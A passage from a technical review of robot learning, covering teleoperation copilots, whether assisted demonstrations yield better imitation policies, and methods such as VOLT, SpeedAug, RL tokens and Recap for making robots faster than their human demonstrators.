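Skilled operators' success rates benefited less, but they still saved time. On ten altered simulation tasks, an expert succeeded 98.8% of the time by teleoperation and 92.6% to 97.4% with SAPS. SAPS cut the expert's average time from 46.0 seconds to between 11.1 and 13.2 seconds. An experienced user with quadriplegia was also faster with SAPS, yet preferred teleoperation and found it less work on the real arm. Some people may value control over speed, particularly when the arm is for their own use.

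### Could the copilot replace the demonstrations?

Using a copilot to collect demonstrations is somewhat circular, because if it can already mesh a gear, an engineer could let it do so without an operator. Sha and colleagues' simulations support this objection. The Residual Copilot and a lookup table did the tasks without an operator, and 2,000 of their successful runs were enough to train a policy that made 99% progress on the gear and peg by itself. Researchers at Microsoft similarly trained a residual policy in simulation, but to correct a VLA's commands instead of a person's. Average success on five real tasks rose from 42% to 76%, and the successful runs could be used to retrain the VLA without further teleoperation.

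The usual argument for training a copilot is that a local correction is easier to learn than a whole task. A copilot that learns by trial and error starts practicing near the right place because the operator brings it there. Without an operator, it might search for a long time before first earning the reward for success. The copilot also doesn't need to know which object to pick up, or why. Schaff and Walter's spacecraft copilot could help with two different tasks because the pilot supplied the destination.

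An operator and a policy can therefore produce a good demonstration together even if each is weak at part of the task. For example, an operator might choose the correct part 95% of the time but insert it only half the time, while a policy might choose correctly only 10% of the time but insert 90% of parts. Alone, the operator would succeed in about 48% of attempts and the policy in about 9%. If the operator chose the part and the policy inserted it, they would succeed in about 86%. SAPS shows the same pattern on the real arm, where π0.5 rarely succeeded alone but more than doubled the operators' success rate.

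The reply is weak when the task is always the same. If every gear goes on the same shaft, the operator has few choices to make, and the simulator that trained the copilot can also produce complete runs of the task. The reply is also weak when the policy is already good. On CALVIN, a simulated kitchen benchmark, π0.5 completed 91.3% of subtasks alone and 94.9% with an expert's help through SAPS, so the policy has little left to learn from assisted demonstrations.

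In other tasks, the local correction is the hardest part to learn. The Residual Copilot needs software that can track the parts and a realistic simulation of the contact. Both are much easier to provide for a rigid gear than for a towel, so this kind of copilot may be unavailable for some of the tasks where operators need the most help.

Assisted demonstrations can still be useful on a task the copilot has mastered. The Residual Copilot needs position estimates for known parts, but the demonstrations can be used to teach the skill it learned in simulation to a policy that works from ordinary camera images instead. They also include real lighting, backgrounds and camera noise, which simulated images may get wrong.

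## Whether assisted demonstrations train better policies

A copilot can help an operator finish a task but still produce recordings that a robot learns poorly from. It may react to information the policy doesn't receive, or correct mistakes that the policy will later have to handle alone. The direct test is to train some policies on assisted demonstrations and others on unassisted ones, then compare the policies.

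### Equal attempts and equal successes

*Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy* includes such a test for gear meshing. Sha and colleagues picked five novices at random from the user study of their Residual Copilot and trained diffusion policies on recordings of those novices' successful attempts. Each policy received images from one camera in front of the robot and the gripper's position, orientation and opening, but not the estimates of the gears' positions that the copilot uses.

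The team compared assisted and unassisted demonstrations in two ways. It first took an equal number of attempts with and without the copilot and trained on all the successes. It then trained on an equal number of successes from each. The table gives the number of successful grasps and insertions in 20 trials per policy.

| Training data | Unassisted: grasp / insert | Assisted: grasp / insert |
|---|---|---|
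| Equal attempts | 7 / 1 | 18 / 11 |
| Equal successes | 6 / 0 | 19 / 9 |

Comparing policies after equal numbers of attempts favours the copilot in two ways, because assisted operators succeed more often and may also move better when they succeed. Suppose the five novices succeeded in 30 of their 50 attempts alone and 45 of 50 with help. The assisted policy would have 50% more demonstrations to learn from, and might do better for that reason alone. Training each policy on 30 successes would remove this advantage. When the team trained both policies on equal numbers of successes, most of the gap between them remained, so the quality of the demonstrations must explain much of it.

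If the two policies were equally good, a split as uneven as 9 to 0 would occur only about 1 time in 800. That calculation accounts for chance in the test trials, but not in the choice of the five people or in training. The result also comes from a single task. Equal numbers of successful demonstrations don't guarantee equal coverage of the table, since novices working alone may have succeeded mostly when the gear was in an easy position.

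Sha and colleagues attribute the gap to consistency. Assisted operators approached the shaft and made contact in similar ways each time, while successful unassisted recordings often included large corrections, abrupt recoveries and accidental contacts.

### A copilot that improves as data accumulates

Luo, Peng and colleagues (2024) found a much smaller effect in *Human-Agent Joint Learning for Efficient Robot Manipulation Skill Acquisition*. An operator first records a few demonstrations alone, and the team trains a diffusion copilot on them. The operator then records more with the copilot's help, and the team retrains it on everything collected so far. As the copilot improves, the operator can give it more control.

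Ten people used the system for three simulated tasks with a robot hand, working for three minutes with help and three without. Half started with help. On every task, both groups succeeded more often and collected demonstrations faster with help. In pick-and-place, success rose from 52% to 87% in one group and from 45% to 94% in the other, and successful recordings per hour rose from 176 to 320 and from 120 to 324. Gains were smaller in the hammer task, where success rose from 42% to 67% and from 34% to 56%.

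The team then trained policies either on 40 demonstrations that an expert made without assistance, or on 10 of those plus 30 assisted ones. Each cell gives success with the 40 unassisted demonstrations first, then with the mixture.

| Policy | Pick and place | Open a door | Use a hammer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple behaviour cloning | 30% / 50% | 22% / 57% | 39% / 40% |
| Behaviour cloning with memory | 54% / 67% | 47% / 50% | 27% / 25% |
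| Diffusion policy | 73% / 76% | 77% / 78% | 88% / 89% |

Assistance hardly changed the performance of the diffusion policy, which was the best of the three in every case. Assistance helped the simple policy much more on two tasks, perhaps because that policy tends to average conflicting movements and so benefits most from consistent ones.

On a real arm with a gripper, diffusion policies succeeded in 42 of 60 trials after training on unassisted data and 37 of 60 after training on a mixture of assisted and unassisted data. The simple policies succeeded in 46 and 48, respectively. Assistance therefore brought no clear improvement per demonstration there, but it did speed up collection, from 121 to 151 recordings an hour for four volunteers on one of the tasks.

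These results don't contradict the gear experiment. Sha and colleagues' unassisted data came from novices working with less than 1 mm of clearance, whereas Luo and colleagues' came from an expert who was about as quick and successful as the assisted operators. The copilots were also trained differently. Luo and colleagues' copilot learned from operators' recordings, so it could add little to an expert's demonstrations. The Residual Copilot learned by trial and error in simulation, so it could add movements the novices didn't know how to make.

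### What to record as the action

When a copilot adds a correction $r$ to the operator's command $h$, the robot carries out $a = h + r$, and an engineer can store any of the three as the action for a policy to copy. Suppose a peg is 10 mm to the right of a hole. The operator commands 6 mm to the left, and the copilot adds another 4 mm. A policy that copies the stored action perfectly would behave as follows.

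| Recorded action | Copilot absent at deployment | Copilot still running |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's command | Moves 6 mm and misses | Moves 6 mm, and the copilot adds 4 mm |
| Copilot's correction | Moves 4 mm and misses | Still needs an operator to command the rest |
| Combined motion | Moves 10 mm and reaches the hole | Reaches the hole if the copilot leaves a correct command alone |

Real commands vary, which gives the combined motion another advantage. Let $a^*$ be the right movement and $e$ the operator's error. If the copilot removes a fraction $c$ of the error, then

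$$h = a^* + e, \qquad a = a^* + (1 - c)\,e$$

If the operator's errors typically spread over 5 mm and $c = 0.8$, the combined motion varies by only 1 mm. If the errors average zero, a policy trained on the commands could learn the right movement, but it would need about 25 times as many recordings to match the precision of one trained on the combined motion. If the operator always stops 4 mm short, more recordings of the commands won't correct the error, but the combined motion would be only 0.8 mm short.

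In *NestDex*, Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained policies on the combined motion of an operator and a copilot. The operator steered an arm directly and controlled a 20-joint hand through a single lever, called a clutch. Pulling the lever advanced a learned hand skill, such as a grasp, and releasing it reversed the skill. The final policy controlled both arm and hand without the copilot. For comparison, the same operator collected demonstrations with a finger-tracking camera. Each policy learned from 20 successful demonstrations and was tested in 20 trials.

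| Task | Policy from camera-tracked data | Policy from copilot data |
|---|---|---|
| Put a bottle in a bin | 40% | 60% |
| Move two blocks at once | 20% | 80% |
| Move an ingredient and a pot | 75% | 85% |
| Pick up a carrot with tongs | No successful demonstrations | 65% |

Time per successful demonstration also fell, even counting the time spent recording the hand skills, for example from 122 to 36 seconds with the two blocks. But without the copilot, the operator had to hold a hand up to a camera while moving the leader arm, so a better glove might have closed part of the gap.

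Combined motion can also serve as the training label when an operator corrects a robot. In *BlenDAgger*, Smith, Sun and colleagues (2026) let a partly trained policy run until the operator saw a mistake and intervened. The robot then followed a blend of the operator's and the policy's commands, and the team retrained the policy on that blend. After five rounds with experienced demonstrators, the success rate on two real tasks was at least 30 percentage points higher than when the operator took full control during corrections.

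If the copilot changes something other than motion, such as the arm's stiffness in *Stiffness Copilot*, a recording of motion alone may be incomplete. When the operator's target is 2 cm behind the surface of a vase, the arm presses with 6 newtons at a stiffness of 300 newtons per metre and with 60 newtons at 3,000. A policy trained only on positions would learn the same command in both cases, so the recorded action needs to include stiffness. The study tested operators but did not train policies on their recordings.

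### Teaching the policy to call for help

An engineer can also record the moment when the operator hands over to an automatic helper, and keep using the helper at deployment. Van Haastregt and colleagues do this with four types of helper, which they call Teleoperation Augmentation Primitives. An axis lock holds chosen directions or angles fixed, so that a needle keeps its angle while the operator moves it forward. A perching waypoint sends the gripper to a preset position with a useful camera view. An anchor saves the current position for later use. A routine performs a fixed sequence, such as gripping a cap, turning it, letting go, turning back and repeating.

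The operator starts a primitive in mid-demonstration by speaking a command, choosing from a menu in the headset or pressing a controller button. The rig records the robot's ordinary action $x_t$ together with a trigger channel:

$$a_t = [x_t,\; p_t], \qquad p_t \in \{-1, +1\}^K$$

Here $K$ is the number of primitives, and each entry of $p_t$ is $+1$ for a short period around the start of its primitive. The policy learns to predict these entries along with the motion. At run time, when a predicted entry rises above zero, its primitive controls the robot until it finishes, and then the policy takes over again.

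To make a fair comparison in simulation, the team started from existing unassisted demonstrations. Software replayed each one up to the point where an operator could have called for help, ran the primitive, and continued to the end. The team kept the recordings that still succeeded, 165 of 200 on one task and 169 of 200 on the other. This controls well for operator skill, but no operator used the primitives in these demonstrations. Each cell in the table gives success over 1,500 trials.

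| Task | Unassisted data | Assisted data, trigger removed | Assisted data with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a nut over a peg | 37.2% | 29.7% | 53.1% |
| Put a mug in a drawer | 20.3% | 24.3% | 32.3% |

On the nut task, copying the assisted motion without the trigger worked worse than copying unassisted demonstrations. The policy had only a wrist camera, which couldn't see the peg during the grasp. The primitive moved the gripper above the peg using the gripper's measured position, which the policy didn't receive. On the mug task, copying the motion alone gave about a third of the improvement.

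Every demonstration in the three real-robot tests was assisted, so the tests show only whether policies do better when they can trigger primitives. In 21 trials per policy, those with the trigger succeeded 13 times at drawing liquid from a vial, compared with 12 for those without it. The results were 15 and 13 for moving liquid between containers, and 14 and 8 for unscrewing a cap. Even the difference in unscrewing could be due to chance. But the unscrewing primitive removed the cap every time the policy started it from a suitable position, whereas the policy without the trigger often pulled too early.

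Tang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Like Manipulation through RL-Augmented Teleoperation and Mixture-of-Dexterous-Experts VLA*, found a larger difference when a two-handed robot peeled an apple. During demonstrations, the operator pressed a foot pedal to have a copilot turn the apple in the robot's hand. A policy that could call the same copilot peeled 73% of the target area on average and finished in 30% of trials. A policy trained to copy the copilot's finger movements peeled 25% and never finished. This second policy usually dropped the apple or failed to turn it after the first strip.

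The grasps in *NestDex* were easier to copy than this continuous turning. Calling a helper makes sense when a policy can't reproduce the motion, but the policy must call it at the right time. On the nut task, the policy started the primitive before holding the nut in 163 of the 1,500 trials and chose the wrong waypoint in 219. When it avoided both errors, it succeeded 78% of the time. On the mug task, it started the carrying routine 106 times with nothing in the gripper, and all of those trials failed.

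### How assistance can harm the data

Operators who trust a copilot to finish an insertion have little reason to aim carefully. The combined motion may still be good, but the recorded commands become less useful. Sha and colleagues' copilot can't adapt to changes in how operators behave, because it trained with a fixed recording. Luo and colleagues retrain their copilot during collection, which lets it adapt to these changes.

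Retraining also feeds the copilot's own habits back into its training data. Discarding failed recordings removes habits that cause failure, but not a slow approach or an unnecessary turn in an attempt that still succeeds. This did no visible harm over the range that Luo and colleagues tested. On the hammer task, a diffusion policy trained on ten unassisted demonstrations succeeded 45% of the time. Adding 10, 20 and 30 assisted demonstrations raised this to 71%, 79% and 89%, while adding the same numbers of unassisted ones raised it to 67%, 82% and 88%. Thirty recordings may be too few for a bad habit to build up.

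A copilot trained in simulation also favors certain motions. Training penalized the Residual Copilot for tilting the gripper, so its demonstrations probably contain few tilted approaches. Such demonstrations suit placing a gear on an upright shaft but would prepare a policy poorly for reaching under a shelf.

More consistent demonstrations may also leave out recoveries. If a copilot always keeps a peg within 1 mm of its path, the recordings contain no examples of returning from 5 mm away. But more varied demonstrations also include the clumsy recoveries that seem to have hurt the unassisted gear policies. In Smith and colleagues' experiments, blended corrections were 14% more similar to earlier training data than fully human ones, yet they generally trained better policies. Their method starts each correction from a mistake the policy has made, so the data still include some recoveries.

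A copilot may harm the data most when it overrides the operator's intent. If the instruction is to take the left cup and the copilot pulls the gripper to the right one, the grasp can still succeed. An automatic check for success would then keep the recording, and a policy trained on it would learn the wrong meaning of the instruction.

Smith and colleagues let operators regain control by pushing harder. The policy's share of the blend is

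$$\alpha = f(S, M)\,f(C, M), \qquad f(w, M) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-10(w - M - 0.5)}}$$

where $S$ measures how closely the two commands agree in direction, $C$ is the policy's confidence, and $M$ is the strength of the operator's push from 0 to 1. With perfect agreement and full confidence, the policy has a share of 91% when $M = 0.2$, 25% when $M = 0.5$ and almost nothing when $M = 1$. The software smooths these values over time, so control doesn't jump from one to the other.

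Luo and colleagues let the operator set the copilot's share by hand or use the rule

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \cos\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the operator's last command and the motion the robot carried out. The copilot gets more control when the two agree. Taken literally, this rule has an awkward consequence. If the operator regains full control, the robot does exactly what the operator commands, so $\theta$ is zero and the copilot gets full control at the next step. Smoothing would soften the switch, but a rule that compares the operator's command with the copilot's own proposal would avoid it.

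### Novices and skilled operators

The gear experiment shows that a copilot can make novices' demonstrations more useful. It included no expert working alone, so it can't show whether assisted novices produce better data than a skilled operator. Luo and colleagues did compare with an expert, and their best policies learned about equally well from either source.

Smith and colleagues' results suggest that skilled operators can benefit too, at least when correcting a policy. Two of the paper's authors supplied the expert corrections, so they knew which method they were using. When 14 novices provided the corrections, blending gave better policies in three of four comparisons, but the improvements were smaller than with the experts' data.

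The evidence that assistance can outperform unaided operators is stronger for tasks in which a robot has to move an object within its hand. In Tang and colleagues' tests, operators successfully rotated a ball or an apple in 34% of attempts by direct control, compared with 89% for the copilot. Even experienced operators couldn't turn the apple steadily enough to peel it. In *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the operator sets targets for the robot's fingertips and the object it holds, and a controller trained in simulation works out the finger movements. Operators completed 75% of attempts across seven tasks, such as using a screwdriver and replacing a light bulb, compared with averages between 0% and 6% for three other ways of controlling the same hand.

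The team then trained policies on 50 assisted demonstrations of each of three shorter tasks. The policies installed a bulb in 47% of trials, drove nails with a hammer in 73% and swept with a brush in 40%. The team had no policies trained on unassisted data for comparison, because the other control methods couldn't reliably produce the demonstrations. The policies trained on assisted data did more than operators could demonstrate through the other interfaces, but much of the added skill came from practice in simulation.

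Copying still limits what a policy can gain from an assisted operator. In *NestDex*, the operator and copilot completed all 20 attempts at each task, while policies trained on their recordings succeeded in 60% to 85% of trials. Compressing the 20 hand-joint commands into ten numbers made them easier to learn and raised success to between 75% and 100%, at best matching the operator and copilot.

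## Robots that outperform their demonstrators

Engineers can make a robot finish a task sooner than its demonstrator by having it repeat the demonstrated movements faster. Operators move slowly because of delay, awkward controls and caution, and the trained robot has little need for most of that slowness. Cutting out detours is harder because the robot has to find movements that no recording contains.

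### Why faster playback fails

A typical policy outputs a list of target positions, and an engineer can send that list to the robot at twice the usual rate, but the hardware still has a top speed. Suppose the gripper takes 0.4 seconds to close, and the operator began to lift 0.5 seconds after starting to close it. At double speed, the lift begins after 0.25 seconds, when the fingers are still partly open, and the arm rises without the object. *KinetIQ Ascend*, in which the robot company Humanoid describes how it trains its factory humanoids, reports this failure. Objects don't speed up either, so a swinging tea bag takes as long to swing back as it did in the demonstration.

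In *VOLT*, Ramirez Sanchez, Evans and colleagues (2026) tested two simple ways of running an arm at two and four times the demonstrated speed. In one, they trained the policy on ordinary demonstrations and had the robot skip some of its predicted actions. The success rate fell as the speed rose. The robot skipped small but necessary steps, such as lining up behind a cup before pushing it, and consecutive camera images differed more than they had in training.

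In the other, they removed frames from the demonstrations before training, so the policy learned from the larger changes between the remaining frames. The robot became faster still, but at four times the speed its success rate dropped sharply. It often missed the cup, and by the time it reacted, the gripper was already far away.

### Choosing which parts to speed up

The obvious remedy is to speed up only the easy parts. If segment $i$ of a demonstration lasts $T_i$ and the robot runs it $n_i$ times as fast, the new duration is

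$$T' = \sum_i \frac{T_i}{n_i}$$

Suppose a 20-second demonstration contains 8 seconds of careful work and 12 seconds of carrying. If the robot carries three times as fast but does the careful work at the same speed, the task takes 12 seconds, which is only 1.7 times as fast as the demonstration. Even instant carrying would leave 8 seconds. How much faster the robot can be therefore depends largely on whether the careful work needs all the time the operator took.

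In VOLT, a vision-language model watches the video of each demonstration and labels the segments that the robot can safely speed up. An engineer chooses the speed-up factors. Across five tasks, the resulting policies were on average about 2.13 times as fast as policies trained on the original recordings, with similar success rates. The largest speedup was 2.57 times, on a pick-and-place task. On plug insertion, the average time fell from 46.1 to 19.3 seconds and success rose from 53% to 63%. Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues attribute such improvements in success to the shorter demonstrations, which give the policy fewer decisions to get wrong.

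The labels matter more for reliability than for speed. When the team removed the examples and most of the guidance from the model's instructions, plug insertion took about the same time (18.9 seconds) but succeeded in only 32% of attempts. Labels based on motion alone can also go wrong. SAIL, an earlier method, sped up while carrying a tower of loose blocks because the path was a straight line, and the tower fell apart.

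Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *SPEEDTUNING*, use trial and error to choose the pace. They leave the copied policy unchanged and train a second policy that picks a speed multiplier $v$ from a short list, using recent camera images and joint readings. Its reward at each step is

$$r = \alpha v^2 + r_{\text{task}}$$

where $r_{\text{task}}$ rewards success and $\alpha$ sets how much speed counts. In a task where an ALOHA robot threw away a used tea bag, the second policy chose double speed for grasping the swinging tag and four times the speed for the final throw. Pouring almonds fell from 500 control steps to 200. The speed-up exceeded 2.4 times on all six tasks, three of them in simulation, though success on the real tasks was slightly lower.

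Neither method lets the robot learn by practice how to correct a movement that fails at high speed. In *SpeedAug*, Nam, Cho and colleagues (2025) do this with reinforcement learning. They first speed up the demonstrations by random factors, so the policy learns to make the same movement at many tempos. The robot then practises, and a success after $T$ steps is worth

$$\gamma^T, \qquad 0 < \gamma < 1$$

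With a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 for success is worth 0.37 after 100 steps and 0.13 after 200. The robot therefore gains by finishing sooner, but only if it still succeeds.

Nam and colleagues began with 1.4 hours of demonstrations for a real robot arm that put blocks in a box. Sixteen minutes of practice raised the rate from 11.4 to 20.76 successes a minute, or 1.8 times, without increasing the number of resets per success. The robot learned to carry blocks quickly and approach them carefully. Policies trained on only one tempo improved little in the same 16 minutes. The team also tested SpeedTuning in simulation, but it never reached their combined targets for speed and success on the can, nut and kitchen tasks. This may be because SpeedTuning keeps the task policy fixed, and changing the pace can't correct a faulty movement.

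### Borrowing the pace of unhindered hands

Moon, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Retiming Robot Demonstrations with a Learned Speed Prior*, take the pace from people who weren't teleoperating at all. They trained a network on two large collections, one of teleoperated recordings and one made with hand-held grippers. Given the shape of a path, the wrist-camera images along it and the instruction, the network predicts how fast each group would move at each point. If $\hat{v}(s)$ is the predicted speed after the gripper has covered distance $s$, the new time for that point is

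$$\hat{t}(s) = \int_0^s \frac{ds'}{\hat{v}(s')}$$

Distance here includes rotation and the opening and closing of the gripper. The path stays the same, and pauses disappear because the gripper covers no distance during them.

When the team applied the hand-held pace to teleoperated paths, the arm sped up by a factor of 1.57 next to grasps and releases but only 1.28 between them. So the operators had lost proportionally more time around contact. A method like VOLT is likely to label these same moments as careful work, so some of the slowness it preserves may come from the interface rather than the task.

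On 120 simulated tasks, a version of π0.5 trained on the retimed recordings succeeded 57.7% of the time at twice the default speed. The default policy, sped up uniformly to nearly the same pace, succeeded 53.3% of the time. (At normal speed it managed 46.2%, but slow attempts could run out of time.)

The team recorded all the demonstrations with a hand-held gripper and retimed them to the pace of the quickest quarter. A real arm then stacked three cups in 3.50 seconds on average, compared with 6.02 for the default policy, and both succeeded in 29 of 30 trials. Training on the quickest quarter alone led to only 9 successes in 30 trials. The slower recordings still contained useful movements and needed only a change in timing.

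The robot also needed a controller that slows down when a joint nears its limits. The default policy folded a towel in 4 of 30 trials with an ordinary controller and in 29 of 30 with the new one. Moon and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't make the robot move faster than somebody has demonstrated. SpeedAug and SpeedTuning don't have this limit, but they require the robot to practise each task.

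### Practice that starts from a copied policy

A robot that starts with random movements would almost never plug in a cable, but one that starts with a policy copied from demonstrations succeeds some of the time. Reinforcement learning can then favour the actions that led to its better attempts, including actions that no operator demonstrated.

Physical Intelligence, the company that developed π0.5, described a method called Recap in *π\*0.6* (2025). Recap combines demonstrations, practice, and corrections in which an expert takes over after a mistake. It is hard to work out which action caused a success or failure. A robot may fail to fit the coffee holder into an espresso machine because it gripped the holder at a bad angle much earlier.

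Recap therefore trains a value function, a model that predicts the negative of the number of steps left in the task. An action probably helped if the prediction rises from −200 to −150 after it, and probably did harm if the prediction falls to −260. The VLA trains on both good and bad actions, each with a label based on this change. At run time, the VLA is given the label for good actions so that it produces them.

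Practice more than doubled both the success rate and the number of successes per hour in espresso making. The final policies succeeded more than 90% of the time at making espresso, folding laundry and assembling boxes. One robot made espresso drinks from 5:30 a.m. to 11:30 p.m. Physical Intelligence notes that corrections have limited value, because a person has to notice the right moment to intervene and then make a good correction.

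### RL tokens

Recap retrains the whole VLA. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (March 2026) instead trains two small networks that run alongside the VLA. They learn fast enough to improve the robot's behaviour after each attempt, and the method suits short, precise stages such as the last millimetre of an insertion.

The company first adds an encoder and a decoder to the VLA. The encoder compresses the VLA's internal description of the scene into one short list of numbers, called the RL token. The decoder has to reconstruct the original description from the token, so the encoder has to keep the information the decoder needs. The company then freezes this part.

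The two small networks, an actor and a critic, both receive the token. The actor also receives the chunk of actions that the VLA proposes, and outputs an edited version. The critic estimates how much reward a chunk will lead to. In outline, the actor learns to choose a chunk $a$ that maximises

$$Q(z, a) - \beta\,d(a, \tilde{a})$$

where $z$ is the token, $\tilde{a}$ the VLA's proposal, $Q$ the critic's estimate, $d$ a measure of how far the two chunks differ, and $\beta$ the weight of that difference. The actor stays close to the VLA unless the critic predicts a clear gain. During training, the company sometimes hides the VLA's proposal from the actor, which would otherwise tend to copy it. The networks update hundreds of times a second.

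The company tried the method on four tasks: driving a tiny screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable, and plugging in a power cord. Driving the screw needs sub-millimetre precision, but the screwdriver's tip is about 10 cm from the robot's grip, so a tilt of one degree at the grip moves the tip by about 1.7 mm. Practice made the most precise stages of the tasks up to three times as fast.

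For the Ethernet insertion, training took two hours and used only 15 minutes of robot data. Resets and other overhead took up the rest. The median lengths were:

| Who controlled the robot | Median length of an insertion |
|---|---|
| Copied policy | 228 steps |
| Teleoperator | 146 steps |
| Policy after practice | 66 steps |

The policy copied from the operators was much slower than they were. Practice then saved 162 steps, of which the first 82 brought the robot level with the operators and the other 80 made it faster than them. After practice, half of the robot's attempts were faster than every teleoperated demonstration in the dataset, so the result doesn't depend on a few slow operators. It covers only the insertion, not picking up the cable or finding the socket.

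### Raising the speed in steps

Humanoid trains the whole VLA by reinforcement learning on real two-armed robots that practise around the clock. The company had to raise the playback speed gradually. In one run, a policy earned an average reward of about 0.8 at 60 actions a second. At 75, the reward fell to about 0.4, then recovered with practice. The reward fell and recovered again at 90. When the original policy ran directly at 90, it failed too often to learn from its attempts.

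| Task | Days of practice | Throughput per hour | Average time per cycle or attempt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving steel rings to a conveyor | 5 | 291 to 412 | 27.2 s to 19.5 s | 60% to 67% of picks |
| Handing bottles to a person | 3 | Up 85% | Down 35% | 80% to 98% |
| Lifting totes with both arms | 4 | 122 to 279 | 22.9 s to 12.8 s | 78% to 99% |

In the ring task, the robot practised only the picking, but it also made its transfers to the conveyor at the higher speed without becoming less reliable. The robot that practised with bottles improved its throughput with snack cans by 40% and with soft bags by 13%. Gains can therefore spread to objects and stages the robot hasn't practised, though they are smaller when it has to use a different grasp.

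These comparisons are better controlled than a simple before-and-after test because about one episode in ten used the original policy, which let the company tell whether conditions had changed. In one run, the average reward rose from about 0.6 to 0.75, but the original policy's reward rose by just as much, so the increase was not evidence of learning.

### Learning progress and ignoring the actions

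All these methods begin by copying the operator's movements. Li and colleagues, who defined the restricted action set, use demonstrations in a different way. Their algorithm learns how close each situation is to the goal and ignores how the operator got there. For a demonstration that takes $T$ steps, a network learns to give the state at step $t$ a score of

$$f(s_t) = \delta^{\,T-t}$$

With $\delta = 0.95$, the goal scores 1, a state 10 steps before it scores 0.60, and a state 30 steps before it scores 0.21. The reward for moving from one state to the next is the increase in the score. An earlier method by Lee and colleagues worked this way too, but it pushed the scores of the robot's own states towards zero. If the robot tried a diagonal, its score would drop and it would return to the operator's route.

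Li and colleagues fill in the missing scores from the robot's own attempts. They run the network several times with random parts switched off. If its answers agree, they treat the score as reliable. When an attempt passes through two reliable states, the states between them receive

$$\delta^{\,m_k}, \qquad m_k = \left(1 - \frac{k}{n}\right) m_0 + \frac{k}{n}\, m_n$$

Here $m_0$ and $m_n$ are the estimated numbers of steps from the first and second reliable states to the goal, $n$ is the number of steps the robot took between them, and $k$ counts those steps. Suppose the robot leaves the operator's route 30 steps from the goal and rejoins it 6 steps later, 10 steps from the goal. Halfway along this shortcut, the estimate is 20 steps and the score is 0.36. The robot collects the same reward in 6 steps that it would collect in 20 steps on the operator's route.

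Early in training, the algorithm sets most of these new scores to zero, and it uses them more as training goes on. Without this precaution, the robot trained on poor estimates and failed to learn a simulated picking task.

The simplest test was a grid where the demonstrator could move only along rows and columns, while the robot could also move diagonally. The demonstration took 32 steps, and the shortest possible route took 24. The new algorithm averaged 25.2 steps, and every other method averaged more than 32. In a simulated maze, demonstrations limited to a tenth of the robot's acceleration took 264 steps on average. Lee and colleagues' method took about 113, and the new algorithm took between 100 and 105. Most of the gain in the maze therefore came from rewarding progress instead of actions, and filling in the scores cut the number of steps by about another 10%.

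Two of the other methods tested in the maze reward the robot for being hard to tell apart from the demonstrator. The one that judges states and actions reached the goal in 69% of trials, and the one that judges only how the state changes reached it in 51%, compared with 100% for the new algorithm. In a task where a simulated arm pushes an object, the new algorithm's advantage over copying grew as the restrictions on the demonstrator became tighter, as the theory predicts, because a tighter restriction leaves more room for improvement.

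People recorded 550 demonstrations in simulation for the test on a real arm, using buttons that moved the gripper along one axis at a time. The robot also practised in simulation. The real arm then picked up a cube in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for a policy that only copied the demonstrations.

The task was easy in other respects. The cube started in one of three fixed places, the gripper always pointed down, and the policy received the cube's position instead of camera images. Lifting a cube also has a recognisable end state, which the algorithm needs.

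### Faster than whom?

A robot described as "superhuman" or faster than its demonstrations may have been compared with a policy trained to copy those demonstrations, a person teleoperating the robot, or a person using their bare hands. The table shows which comparison each result uses.

| Method and task | Speed or throughput gain | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| VOLT, five tasks | 2.1 times on average | Copied policy |
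| SpeedTuning, six tasks | More than 2.4 times | Copied policy |
| SpeedAug, blocks | 1.8 times | Copied policy |
| Learned speed prior, cups | 1.7 times | Policy copied from hand-held recordings |
| Recap, espresso | More than 2 times | Policy before practice |
| KinetIQ Ascend, three tasks | 1.4 to 2.3 times | Copied policy |
| Goal progress, real arm | 8 times | Copied policy |
| Goal progress, simulated maze | About 2.6 times | Restricted computer demonstrator |
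| RL tokens, Ethernet | 3.5 times | Copied policy |
| RL tokens, Ethernet | 2.2 times | Teleoperator |

Beating a copied policy is the weakest of these achievements, because the copy may be slower than the people it learned from. The copied Ethernet policy took 1.6 times as long as the teleoperators, so a robot 1.4 times as fast as that policy would still be slower than they were. Humanoid says its ring-moving policy runs at 1.5 times the speed of its demonstrations, but that figure is the playback rate. A robot with a higher playback rate can still take longer to complete a whole cycle if it misses grasps and has to retry.

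The Ethernet result is the clearest evidence that a real robot can outperform its teleoperators, but it doesn't show that the robot is faster than a person working by hand. In Liu and colleagues' trials with four robot hands, people took 2.7 to 10.7 times as long by teleoperation as with their bare hands. If the gap were similar for an Ethernet cable, a robot 2.2 times as fast as a teleoperator would still be slower than a person doing the task by hand.

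None of these studies shows a robot beating bare hands at the same task. Yuan and colleagues give times for two ALOHA tasks that they did not try to speed up. Cutting tape and sticking it to a box takes more than 15 seconds by teleoperation, and putting on a shoe with a Velcro strap takes more than 22. People can do either by hand in under 5 seconds. A robot that matched the operators and then became 2.4 times as fast would still need at least 6 seconds for the tape and 9 for the shoe. The real arm took 12 seconds to pick up a cube, while participants in Liu and colleagues' study took 2.7 seconds to pick up an object by hand and put it down elsewhere.

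### What people still supply

People provided the first demonstrations for almost all of these robots, though scripts or planners generated them for some of the simulated ones. The demonstrations no longer set the robots' final speed, but practice still starts from them.

Somebody also has to define success. The ring-moving robot practised only the picking stage because software could score that stage. In SpeedAug's block task, a person signalled each successful placement and stopped the robot when it did something dangerous or got stuck. Humanoid rewards success, subtracts a little for errors such as a missed grasp, and ends the attempt if the force at the wrist becomes too high. A policy will exploit gaps in the definition, so a robot rewarded only for fast insertion may learn a motion that scratches the socket.

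Recap relies on corrections more than the other methods do. Corrections are optional with RL tokens. Humanoid plans to treat each intervention by a supervisor as a sign of failure, so that robots can keep learning after delivery.

Resets can take more time than practice. In the Ethernet training, 105 of the 120 minutes went to resets and other overhead. SpeedAug's operator handed the robot a new block after each successful grasp, and a person had to take the bottle in every successful bottle handover. A robot could avoid some of this work by undoing its own task, such as unplugging a cable it has plugged in, but some tasks, such as breaking an egg, can't be undone.

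### Language models as robot controllers

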